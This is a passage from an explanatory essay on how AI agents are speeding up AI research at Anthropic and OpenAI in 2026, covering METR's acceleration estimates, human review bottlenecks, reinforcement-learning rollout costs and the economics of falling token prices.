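In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Running that many agents, each with 140,000 tokens of context, would take 7,500 of the chips in the worked example and cost $540,000 a day. Claude's size isn't public and agents don't compute all the time, so Anthropic's bill could be very different.

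Anthropic rates the automation of its research on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work involves at least close collaboration between people and AI, and Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of it. The scale measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes.

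People can still be the bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. If human review takes a fifth of a project's time and agents do the rest, even infinitely fast agents could make the project only 5 times as fast.

Estimates of how much AI has accelerated progress have risen sharply. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and thought a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed in staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

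METR later spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions in November 2026. Thezvi's newsletter issue *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the present acceleration, but that other causes likely played a large part in late 2025. Reasoning models may be one of those causes, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that they drove an acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

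If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it made progress at least 1.4 times as fast. A fourfold gain in labor would make progress 1.8 times as fast with Redwood Research's exponent and 1.6 times with the AI Futures Project's, but only 1.3 times with the one implied by Anthropic's estimate. This favors the higher exponents, but only weakly, because the productivity gain had probably grown by the autumn.

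METR also saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. That counts against the idea that experiments tightly limit progress. But Anthropic wasn't holding its chips fixed while it added agents, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, by the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what twice as many agents would add with the same compute for experiments.

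Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR's report also leaves the central question of the loop open. In an earlier note on the economists' paper, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence for each possible bottleneck wasn't overwhelming, and METR couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

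### Cheaper practice for new models

Cheaper inference also makes part of training cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the rollouts is ordinary inference. If it takes three-quarters of the total time and a new serving engine doubles its speed, the whole process runs 1.6 times as fast.

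No user is waiting for rollouts, the answers a model generates during training, so the operator can use the large batches that make tokens cheapest. The main difficulty is that answers differ in length. At 45 tokens a second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes under 4 minutes and one of 60,000 takes 22 minutes. If training waits for the longest answer, most of the chips sit idle near the end of each round, as they did in early serving systems that waited for a whole batch to finish. Engineers can let training continue with the answers that are ready, but the late ones then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

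Quantization needs more care for training rollouts than for ordinary serving. If the serving engine rounds differently from the training software, the model generating the rollouts differs slightly from the one being trained on them, which can make training unstable. Speculative decoding with the exact acceptance rule avoids this problem because it doesn't change the distribution of answers.

Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of experiments, because researchers testing a new training method often have to generate rollouts for each version. Better serving therefore allows more experiments and makes AI researchers cheaper to run. It is unclear how much capability the extra rollouts add. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies have published little about how results improve with more compute for reinforcement learning.

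### Why the bill may not fall

A lower price leads customers to buy more tokens. If demand has a constant price elasticity e, then

*tokens bought = a constant × price^(−e)*

When the price halves and the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, customers buy 1.4 times as many tokens and spend 29% less. When e is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many and spend 41% more. Economists call the second case a rebound of more than 100%, or the Jevons paradox.

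The outcome is different when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. A provider that doubles its throughput in such a market can sell all the extra tokens. If e is 1.5, it has to cut its price by only 37% to do so, and its revenue rises by 26% on the same chips. Customers get only part of the saving through lower prices, and the fleet's total energy use doesn't fall.

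Use inside AI companies has grown even faster. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started below 1%, and that low base explains much of the 100-fold rise. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August.

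Falling prices can't explain most of that rise. Even at the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI measured for a given level of performance, prices would have dropped less than fivefold over those months. Willison's best guess is that the jump after July happened because researchers gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the researchers spent more because the agents had become more useful, and they would probably have done so even if serving software had not improved.
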